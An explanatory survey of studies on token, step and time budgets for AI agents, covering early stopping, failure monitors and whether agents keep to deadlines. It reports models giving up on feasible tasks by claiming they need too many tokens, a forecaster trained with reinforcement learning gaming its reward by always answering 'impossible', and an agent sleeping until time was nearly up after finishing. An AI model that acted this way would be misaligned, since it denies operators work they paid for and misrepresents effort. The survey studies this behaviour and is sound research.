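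In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The hardest version required 4,095 moves but still fit within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then judged, for each failed response, whether the model had given up because the task supposedly needed too many tokens.

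| Model | Share of failures that involved giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

When models expressed worry that a task was too long, they overestimated their token use by about 24%; otherwise, they underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating leads models to give up, but the researchers asked for the estimates only after the models had responded. A model that had just called a task too long might have given a high estimate to match. The models also had no countdown, so the study doesn't show whether displaying their actual token use would correct the overestimate or make the worry worse.

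Igbinedion and colleagues more than halved the problem by training a model on successful solutions that contained no such worries. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that training can keep early stopping rare, even when a search agent is rewarded for leaving budget unused. They gave about 12,500 questions to their agent and to a version trained without that incentive. The agent missed 77 questions that the other version got right, and it had stopped with searches left on only 41 of them. It correctly answered 417 that the other version missed.

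Operators of Claude agents have to check for early stopping themselves. Anthropic suggests measuring token use on typical tasks without a budget, then starting with a budget that covers 99% of them and adjusting it. Operators could then rerun the same tasks with the budget and compare the results as well as the token counts, to see whether Claude saves tokens by working more efficiently or by leaving work undone.

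## Stopping a run that is unlikely to succeed

Anthropic recommends starting with a budget that covers 99% of typical tasks. Such a budget lets nearly every run that would succeed finish, but it also lets a hopeless run use as much of the budget as the longest successful one. A tighter limit wastes less on failures but ends some runs that would have succeeded, so an operator must decide how many successes to give up for a given saving. An agent could help if it could tell early that it was going to fail.

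For coding agents, the obvious limit is on the number of steps. *TurnCost* (2026) found that step count accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of tool results accounts for only 4%.

### Turn limits on coding agents

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the open-source TRAE Agent. They first ran each model without a limit and recorded how many turns (their term for steps) its runs took. Then they repeated the tasks with limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts. After each tool result, the harness showed the agent how many turns were left. In another version, an agent that used up its turns without finishing received one extension, up to the next percentile.

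| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, $585 | 63 solved, $408 | 62 solved, $322 |
| 75th percentile (about 64, 45 and 66 turns) | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th percentile (about 52, 29 and 50 turns) | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| 25th percentile (about 44, 19 and 39 turns) | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 50th, extendable to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |
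| 25th, extendable to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |

With the limit at the 75th percentile, costs fell by 24% to 68%. Claude and GPT solved four or five fewer tasks, while Gemini solved two more, which Gao and Peng attribute to a useful sense of urgency. But they ran each setting only once, and differences this small on 100 tasks could easily be chance. They then repeated one task that Gemini had solved only with the limit. Gemini succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the limit and 4 of 10 without it, which is not a significant difference.

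The limit on Gemini cut turns by 28% but cost by 68%, because a few very long runs accounted for much of the cost. Gao and Peng had switched off caching, which makes long runs look especially expensive. *TurnCost* estimates that charging the full price for all input overstates the cost of a run about sevenfold when caching works almost perfectly. With caching, the same limits would save a smaller share of the cost.

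Runs with extendable limits cost 6% to 24% less than runs with fixed limits of the same maximum, and agents solved about as many tasks. The saving likely comes from agents working faster when they see a smaller limit, while the extension lets some of the runs that need more turns succeed. With the 50th-percentile limit, the extension raised the number of tasks Claude solved from 63 to 70 at almost the same cost. Gao and Peng attribute the saving to fixed limits wasting turns on easy tasks, which can't be right as stated because unused turns cost nothing. A run that ends after 30 turns costs the same whether the limit is 52 or 64.

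### What the countdown adds

Gao and Peng also estimated how agents would have done without the countdown. They took the unlimited runs and counted every run longer than the limit as a failure.

| Limit | Claude, with / without countdown | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 71 / 63 solved | 65 / 54 | 57 / 54 |
| 50th percentile | 63 / 46 | 52 / 39 | 57 / 40 |
| 25th percentile | 60 / 24 | 26 / 20 | 49 / 24 |

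The gain is large at tight limits, except for Gemini at the 25th percentile. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from showing agents how many of their 120 commands they had used. Without the count, agents tended to use all the commands on exploring and submit nothing.

Agents can often finish sooner because much of a successful run takes place after the problem is solved. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct fix. Agents spent about half or more of these extra steps running tests and other checks. Some checking is necessary because an agent can't see the hidden tests and doesn't know that its fix is correct. But in 1%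 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

These results suggest that the figures without a countdown are too low. TRAE Agent saves its work only when it declares the task done, so Gao and Peng assumed that a run cut off at the limit produced nothing. Many of those runs probably already contained a correct fix. A harness that submits whatever code exists at the limit would recover some of those fixes.

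Software can also use past experience to decide when a fix is good enough. *EET* (2026) tested such a system with GPT-5-mini. The cost of mini-SWE-agent fell by 19%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 55.6% to 56.6%.

### Why a percentile limit saves most on failures

Failing runs tend to be longer, but long runs can still succeed. In Gao and Peng's unlimited runs, Claude solved 63 of the 75 tasks on which it stayed within 64 turns and 12 of the 25 on which it took longer. For Gemini, the figures were 54 of 75 and 9 of 25.

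Those percentiles came from all runs, successful or not. An operator can instead set the limit at a percentile of past successful runs, and so choose roughly what share of successes to lose. If 90% of successful runs finished within 50 steps, a limit of 50 should stop about 10% of runs that would have succeeded, as long as future tasks resemble past ones. The limit usually stops a larger share of the runs that would have failed, and each of those might have continued for many more steps.

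In an example with invented round numbers, 100 runs without a limit produce 60 successes and 40 failures. The input figures use the earlier formula for an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step.

| Runs | Steps each, no limit | Steps each, limit of 50 | Input saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 quick successes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 slow successes | 70 | 50 | 15 million tokens |
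| 20 quick failures | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 slow failures | 100 | 50 | 154 million tokens |

The limit loses 6 of the 60 successes. It saves 23% of the steps and 51% of the input tokens, and over 90% of the saved tokens come from failed runs. With perfect caching at a tenth of the normal price, the saving on input would still be about 45%.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a rule for when early stopping lowers the cost per success. Let g be the share of spending that it avoids, r the share of successes that it loses, and m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending. The cost per success changes by a factor of

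(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so it falls only if g > m + r. A step limit needs no monitoring, so m = 0. In the example, the number of steps per success falls by about 15% (0.77/0.90 ≈ 0.85).

A step limit can save less in practice. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set limits for four models on SWE-bench Verified so that each model would lose about 5% of its successful runs. The limits stopped 18% to 35% of failing runs and saved 10% to 12% of all tokens. Limits that lost 25% of successful runs saved 28% to 38% of tokens. These runs already had a cap of 100 steps, so the savings would be larger compared with no cap.

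Cost per success is misleading as a target on its own because it often favours very tight limits. In Gao and Peng's experiment, Claude's cost per success fell from $7.80 without a limit to $5.22 with a limit at the 25th percentile, but it solved 15 fewer tasks. The cost of each additional success is a better measure. Removing the 75th-percentile limit added $138 in costs and four solved tasks, or about $35 per additional task. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few tasks, but an operator can compare it with the value of a solved task.

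### Can an agent forecast what it still needs?

A step limit treats every run alike. An agent that could predict its remaining cost might ask for more steps when it was close to finishing and stop when it wasn't. Lin and colleagues tested this ability with BAGEN, which works as follows:

1. A model attempts a task, and the researchers record the run and what each turn cost.
2. They show the same model the record up to a certain turn, with a summary of what it has used so far.
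3. The model predicts a range for the budget it still needs, or answers "impossible" if it thinks it can no longer finish within the budget.
4. The researchers repeat this at successive turns and compare the predictions with what actually happened. They leave out the last turn, after which nothing remains to predict.

A range has a coverage of 1 if it contains the true remaining cost and 0 if it doesn't. Its tightness is

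1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost), with a minimum of 0

and its score is coverage times tightness. If a run needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A forecast of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it misses, and one of 100 to 1,300 scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, which requires answering questions by searching; Warehouse, a simulated business with limits on money, time and storage; and SWE-bench. Because the SWE-bench runs were long, they sampled up to 512 turns per model. The table shows the range across the five models.

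| Environment | Tasks solved | Forecasts that covered the true cost, on successful runs | Best at the task | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 33% to 72% | 7% to 44% | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 |
| Search-R1 | 35% to 76% | 0% to 37% | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Sokoban | 7% to 56% | 9% to 46% | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 |
| Warehouse | No success rate | 17% to 50% | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Even the best forecaster missed about half the time, and skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at forecasting the resources it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts were too low more often than too high. Within an environment, weaker models usually underestimated more.

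Models' forecasts did not reliably improve as runs went on. Gemini became much better at judging whether it could finish a Sokoban puzzle, while Qwen became worse at judging whether it could finish SWE-bench tasks. On failing runs, models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their confidence dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with arithmetic that assumed each remaining turn would use as much storage and money as the average turn so far. The models predicted storage use better in most cases, but the arithmetic, which a harness can do without calling a model, was often about as good at predicting spending.

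### Stopping when the agent says "impossible"

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of having the harness end each run at the first "impossible". This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the largest savings and the highest share of forecasts that were false alarms.

The averages hide large differences between environments. In this table, the false alarms are totals for all five models.

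| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 in 2,560 forecasts |
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 in 1,677 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 in 2,843 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 in 6,399 |

Warehouse, the most artificial case, produced the largest savings and 97% of the false alarms. The simulation has no natural success or failure, so the researchers set targets and budgets that made half the runs count as failures. The SWE-bench results are more relevant to coding agents and look better, with 44 of 125 failed runs stopped and no false alarms. But a live system would check at every turn instead of a sample of turns, which would give it more chances to stop a good run by mistake.

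The false-alarm rates that Lin and colleagues report also seem too low. They describe the rates as shares of the forecasts made during successful runs, but the totals they divide by must include forecasts from failed runs. Qwen, for example, solved only 9 of 128 Sokoban puzzles, and 9 runs can't have produced the 1,038 forecasts listed for it. In Warehouse, where half the cases were feasible, GPT-5.2's 176 false alarms are about 27% of the forecasts on feasible cases, twice the published 13.8%.

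### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these forecasts on a smaller version of Sokoban. Supervised training on examples with correct answers raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test cases were feasible, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model's quick improvement from below that level suggests that it mainly lacked the right way to answer.

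Predicting the number of tokens was harder. Coverage rose from 10.5% to between 20% and 54% when the training examples used fairly narrow ranges. Ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true number raised coverage to about 90% or more, but the midpoints were then typically off by around 170%. Adding reinforcement learning gave the best compromise, raising one model's coverage from 37% to 47% and cutting its typical error from 54% to 28%.

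Reinforcement learning collapsed when the model had no supervised training first. In two versions, the model answered "impossible" every time because of how the reward was set. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 and a good range earned up to 1.8, but a range that missed earned nothing. Always answering "impossible" earned an average of 0.1, about five times the untrained model's 0.021. In a third run, the model gave single numbers instead of ranges.

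Even after supervised training, reinforcement learning reduced one model's coverage from 53% to 13% while its average reward rose. With both kinds of training, coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for spending in Warehouse, but it was zero on SWE-bench, where only about half the answers were in a valid format. Models trained on one task kept just 17% to 36% of their reward on another, so an operator can't expect a forecaster trained on puzzles to work for a coding agent.

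### What a replay leaves out

Lin and colleagues replayed finished runs to separate the resources used for forecasting from those used for the task. They say the agents had no budget constraint in those runs. An agent that knew its budget might have worked differently, so a run counted as infeasible in the replay might have finished within budget. Gao and Peng's experiment shows how large this effect can be. Claude solved 60 tasks when it worked under a 25th-percentile limit with a countdown, compared with 24 when they applied the same limit to its unlimited runs afterward.

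A recording also shows only one way a run could have continued. If a run failed, another continuation from the same point might have succeeded, so "impossible" means only "did not succeed this time".

The reported savings also leave out the cost of the forecasts. A live system would have to call the model again at each turn, with the whole history as input. Liang and colleagues measured how much such checks can cost by having leading models judge, from the last three actions and their results, whether coding runs were going to fail. They compared these models with StopLoss, a group of small models trained on the outcomes of past runs.

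| Benchmark and agent | Cost per success with StopLoss | Successes kept by StopLoss | Cost per success with leading models as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | +8% to +117% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | +10% to +35% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 0% to +59% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | −29% to −17% |

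Checking the GPT-5.6 Luna runs on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs themselves. For the Claude runs on that benchmark, Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling good runs from bad ones. Stopping runs based on its checks avoided 16% of the spending and lost 4.3% of the successes, but the checks cost 45% as much as the original runs. By the rule above, the cost per success rose by 35%.

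StopLoss added little enough overhead to avoid this problem, but its results were uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped only 6 of 119 failing GPT runs and none of the failing Claude runs. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it stopped 28% of the GPT runs that would have succeeded, although Liang and colleagues had set its threshold to lose at most 5% of such runs in the calibration data. Longer runs are checked more times, and a single alarm ends a run. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using runs similar to those that will be monitored.

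Wang and colleagues trained an even smaller monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, that reads the task and the last eight steps. They compared it with their step limits, and the table shows the share of all tokens saved.

| Agent's model | Step limit, 5% of successes lost | Monitor, 5% lost | Step limit, 25% lost | Monitor, 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 15.7% | 38.3% | 50.1% |
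| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.4% | 20.4% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 10.0% | 14.6% | 27.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.0% | 16.0% | 30.2% | 37.1% |

The monitor did better than a plain step limit in every case, but the step limit achieved more than half of the monitor's saving without requiring anyone to train or run a monitor.

### Starting again

An operator who stops a run early can use the savings for a second attempt. This helps only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the old one was, which is hard to judge from early signs. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents. They paired successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task and checked how often monitors scored the successful one higher after 20,000 tokens. The monitors, including one adapted from the one by Wang and colleagues, did so about half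 the time, no better than chance.

Monitors can look much better when they compare attempts at different tasks rather than at the same task, because some tasks are harder. But a harness that only detects hard tasks could screen them out before starting a run. The signal improved later in the run. In the largest set of runs, the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one 54% of the time after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, but by then only 23% of runs were still going.

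Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated restarts in which both attempts shared a budget of 75,000 tokens. With the monitor set to restart about half the runs, the agents' success rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than if every run had continued. In 216 of 224 combinations of settings, letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

Restarting worked better when the second attempt could build on the first. Wang and colleagues gave each new attempt a fresh budget and the option of using the code edits from the stopped run. With alarms set to stop 25% of runs that would have succeeded, Qwen3.6-27B solved 71.8% of tasks, compared with 66.6% without stopping and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch. The improvement required 44% more tokens.

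A milder response is to try correcting the agent before stopping it. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller that first tries to redirect an agent that seems stuck in a failing loop. It leaves uncertain cases alone, because an agent making good progress on a difficult task can look much the same. Redirection can also make an agent perform worse. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 send corrective feedback to agents during their runs, the share of tasks solved rose 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B but fell 3.2 points for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

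## Time limits and whether agents can keep to them

An operator who needs a result by nine in the morning, or who rents a machine by the hour, has to limit time itself, because a limit on steps or tokens does not determine when a run will end. As with tokens, the operator can ask the agent to keep to the limit or have software enforce it. Models keep poorly to token limits given in a prompt, and time is harder for them to judge because their own text shows roughly how much they have written but not how long it took.

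### Tokens are not seconds

Each step takes time to generate text and time to run tools, so over a whole run

total time = sum of generation times + sum of tool times

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a token budget is a poor substitute for a deadline. An agent takes 20 steps and writes 500 tokens in each, at 50 tokens per second, so generation takes 200 seconds. The run lasts under four minutes if each tool call takes one second, but more than 23 minutes if each takes a minute, with the same number of tokens.

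Generation speed also varies. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre processor, 8 through a provider's servers and 20 on a consumer graphics card. The model reads and writes the same text in all three cases. A harness can add timestamps to the conversation, and an agent can run a command that reads a clock, but the model normally gets no clock reading partway through a response.

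The speed of the tools can change which model is best. Ma and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four text adventure games and added an artificial delay to each action. With no delay and one or two minutes to play, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on *Detective* than the two larger models because it had time for more moves. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best on all four games.

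### Asking an agent to work for a set time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and automated research. They replaced the benchmarks' own time limits with one instruction to work for the full number of minutes or hours requested. Each agent did each task three times, with requested times that were typically a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours.

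Every run started in a new container. A program outside the container timed the run from when it delivered the task until the agent's session ended. The agent could check the time but could not change the recorded figure. Nothing forced the agent to stop at the requested time. A hidden cutoff ended a run only at twice the longest time requested for that task, and 41 runs reached this cutoff.

The main experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both in the company's Codex harness, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. The typical miss is the geometric mean of the factors by which runs were too long or too short.

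| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Change in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9× | 1.9× |

The last column compares runs of the same task. It comes from a fit in which runtime is proportional to the requested time raised to a power s. If s were 1, an agent asked to take twice as long would do so. Fable's s was 0.24, so by this fit, asking it to take 16 times as long would make its runs about 1.9 times as long. Sol's s was 0.58 and Astra's was 0.90.

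Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, taking a median of 1.8 times the requested time. It stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, after a median of 30% of the requested time. Fable followed requests much better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On five such benchmarks, s was 0.77. In one programming contest, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

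The on-time figure understates how well Astra kept time. To count as on time, a run asked to take 75 seconds had to end within about 4 seconds of that, and a single model call can take longer than 4 seconds. Of Astra's 226 late runs, 167 had the shortest time requested for their task, and most of its overruns were small.

The agents in this experiment were asked to work for a set period, not to finish by a deadline. An agent asked to work for a full 20 minutes has good reason to finish slightly late rather than slightly early. The same agents might keep better to an instruction to finish within 20 minutes, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also has only one run for each combination of task, agent and request.

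### The model matters more than the harness

Fable ran in a different harness from the other two, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped harnesses on 34 tasks. The last column is calculated from their fitted values of s.

| Model | Harness | On time | Change in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 1.2× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 1.9× |
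| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 12.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 8.7× |

Astra responded far more strongly to the request than Fable did in either harness. Its on-time rate still fell by more than half in Claude Code, where every run that missed the requested time finished late. The servers probably caused part of that drop, because the swapped runs went through the gateway OpenRouter. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through OpenRouter, 7 were on time, compared with 12 originally. Astra's steps in Claude Code took a median of 25 seconds, a third of the time allowed by a 75-second request.

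Some of Fable's worst overruns happen because it reasons before checking the time. Asked in Codex to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. It counted the 75 seconds from its first clock reading. A harness could state the start time in the first message, which might prevent this miscount but couldn't interrupt the ten minutes of reasoning.

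### Filling the time

An agent can end on time without doing anything useful in the last part of the run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until time was nearly up. In another 74, it re-checked earlier work. The sleeping was concentrated in tasks that involved tools. Of the 49 such runs that ended on time, Astra slept in 14, re-checked in 24 and was still making progress in 11.

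If an agent has finished its task, sleeping uses almost no tokens but keeps the machine occupied. Re-checking its work uses both tokens and machine time, although it may catch a mistake. An operator who pays by the hour for a powerful processor would often be better off if the agent stopped and reported that it had finished.

Each agent scored the same at the longest time requested for a task as at the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher on only 23% to 25%. Astra ran about 12 times longer, and its score rose on 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%, so it must have fallen on about 13%. Longer runs probably don't make the work worse that often, so some of the changes in both directions are likely due to chance.

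Stopping early lowered scores on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour. An operator can't tell from the final score whether the agent used its time. Many tasks in the suite are questions or small jobs that a capable agent finishes quickly, so a request to work for 20 minutes leaves it with little to do.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) got a less uniform result with enforced limits. Their agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find a published scientific model, work out how to run it and apply it to data from astronomy or genetics. They limited time instead of steps because an agent might read a short file in one step and train a model in the next. In their main experiment, the agents ran on three sizes of Qwen3.5.

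With the two smaller Qwen models, a longer limit led more runs to submit an answer but lowered their average score. With the largest, it raised both. The averages leave out unfinished runs, so a longer limit could lower them by letting weak runs finish, but the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under all three limits. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps only an agent that can use it productively, and that others mainly continue with an approach that isn't working. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit affected the score more than any other setting they varied, including how much the agent was told about the task.

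### Guessing how long a task will take

An operator without data from past runs might ask the agent for an estimate. Garikaparthi tried this with older models on 68 short tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The models seemed to judge by how difficult a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labelled as harder finished sooner, GPT-5 identified the longer task only twice. Guessing would get five or six right. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

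The newer agents in *AgentTime* forecast their runtimes more accurately, but not accurately enough for scheduling. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for a runtime forecast for each of the 222 tasks, then measured the actual runtime in a separate run with no requested duration.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6× |
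| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8× |

Astra keeps close to a requested duration, but its forecasts of how long it needs are typically off by a factor of nearly three, so keeping to a set time and predicting the time needed are separate skills. A timer set to each agent's own forecast would have stopped about a third of Astra's and Fable's runs and about a sixth of Sol's before they finished, and would have given many of the other runs far more time than they used.

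The errors also run in the opposite direction from those in Lin and colleagues' BAGEN, where agents usually underestimated the resources they still needed. The studies' different models, tasks and units could each explain this. So could timing, since BAGEN asked agents for estimates during a run, after they had begun to see what the task involved.

Agents are much better at estimating afterwards how long a run took, as long as the conversation contains clues such as file dates and test reports with running times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on 23 finished tasks. When Sol had the session's log, which contains such clues, its estimates were typically off by only 7%. With these clues removed, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable by a factor of about 2.6.

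Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, the three agents missed by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. The researchers removed the models' hidden reasoning along with the time clues, so its loss may also have contributed. Even so, the test suggests that having the harness print the elapsed time with every tool result would be an easy improvement.

### Bargaining against a clock

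In *AgentTime*, an agent that misjudged the time lost little, because most tasks were finished anyway. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested a situation in which agents that ran out of time lost the whole result. Two agents negotiated a job offer, including salary, bonus and holidays, and had to agree within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate spoken conversation, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute, and the agents were told this rule.

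The table shows how often two agents running on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model then behind ChatGPT, reached a deal.

| Limit | Deals |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 messages | 98% to 100% |
| 240 to 360 seconds, stated once at the start | 4% |
| The same, with the remaining seconds shown at every turn | 32% |

The agents could evidently negotiate a deal quickly when the limit was a number of messages, which they could count. Under a time limit, their messages averaged 93 words, or 37 seconds of speaking time. Five such messages take just over three minutes, so a five-message deal would usually have fitted within even the shortest deadline. The agents had the information to calculate this but didn't act on it.

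When agents could see the remaining time, the content of the offers stayed almost the same, but the agents accepted more of them. After controlling for the deadline and the value of each offer, their odds of accepting were 6.4 times higher.

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act urgently. Agents made more deals with the reminder than with the countdown, even though the reminder didn't tell them how much time was left. They therefore fail partly because they have trouble acting on a deadline they know about, and showing them the time left doesn't fix this by itself.

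In a May 2026 follow-up, agents were told to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. Each of the three models responded differently.

| Model | Deals with the deadline stated once | With remaining time shown | With instructions to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

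Repeating the original deadline at every turn, without the time left, helped the first two models slightly and GPT-5-mini not at all.

The benefit of a countdown also varied across the ten model configurations in the original experiment and was statistically significant in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without the countdown, so its results are uninformative about how it handles time. Qwen3-8B made deals in about 31% of negotiations with reasoning switched off, regardless of the countdown. With reasoning switched on, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message, ran out of time after a few turns, and made deals in 0% to 3% of negotiations. A setting that improves each decision can therefore hurt performance under a real deadline, because it leaves time for fewer decisions.

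All of these models are older than those in *AgentTime*, and the study included no human negotiators for comparison. A harness can still use the study's simplest technique, since it has access to a clock and can add a line about the time to each message. The three models responded very differently, so an operator should test the wording on the model in question.

### Training on time budgets

Ma and colleagues trained the skill directly. They started with Qwen3-8B and a timer tool that reports the elapsed seconds. The model first learned from about a million solutions that a larger Qwen model had written under various time budgets, together with examples from games and data science. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the reward depended on both the answer and the clock:

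- 0 if the response was late
- a small fixed reward if it was on time but wrong
- that fixed reward, plus a reward for correctness, plus λ × U, if it was on time and right

Here λ sets the weight of U, which measures how much of the budget the model used. For a response that took t seconds out of a maximum of T,

U = sin((π/2) × t/T)

A correct answer halfway through the budget gets a U of 0.71, and one at 90% gets 0.99. The curve flattens near the deadline, so the model gains almost nothing by using the last few seconds, and it loses the whole reward if it goes over. During training, the software multiplied the reported generation time by varying factors to imitate faster and slower computers. Otherwise, the model might have learned a fixed conversion from tokens to seconds that would fail on other hardware.

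The table shows how many responses finished on time when each problem's budget was three-quarters of the time the model took without a limit. GPQA is a graduate-level science test.

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Example solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Example solutions, then standard GRPO | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Example solutions, then rewards for time | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

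Most of the improvement came from the examples. The time-based reward added 6.6 points on AIME, which is two problems if the test had 30, as the percentages suggest. In the GRPO row, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers undid much of what the examples had taught, which fits the earlier evidence that such training gives a model no reason to be quick. *Engagement Process* (2026) also warns against inferring budget awareness from accuracy. Versions of Qwen3-8B trained only for correct answers reached 77% to 81% accuracy across all the time budgets in their prompts, but this didn't show that they adjusted to those budgets.

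After full training, the model scored 33.3% on AIME, 36% on GPQA and 52% on MATH under the shortened budgets, compared with 26.7%, 20% and 42% for the original. It also reasoned for longer when it had more time, which the original Qwen models hardly did. But it still missed 44–48% of its deadlines.

Ma and colleagues also report large gains on text adventure games. All four test games were among the 16 used for training, so those scores are little evidence of how well the skill carries over to new tasks. The reward for using up the budget may not suit every operator. It makes sense for a game in which more moves earn more points, but on a simple question it encourages the model to take longer than necessary.

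### What an outside timer has to do

Even the agents best at keeping to time limits overrun them, so an operator with a firm deadline needs a software timer. The timer has to do several things that a request to the agent cannot.

The timer that enforces a time limit must keep running while a tool hangs. In a basic harness, the model gets no further turn until the tool returns, so an agent waiting on a hung command can't check whether its time is up. A harness that checks the time only between steps has the same problem. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a clock-time limit that cancels the run at the next point where the program can be interrupted, but it checks its working-time limit only periodically, for example when it calls the model.

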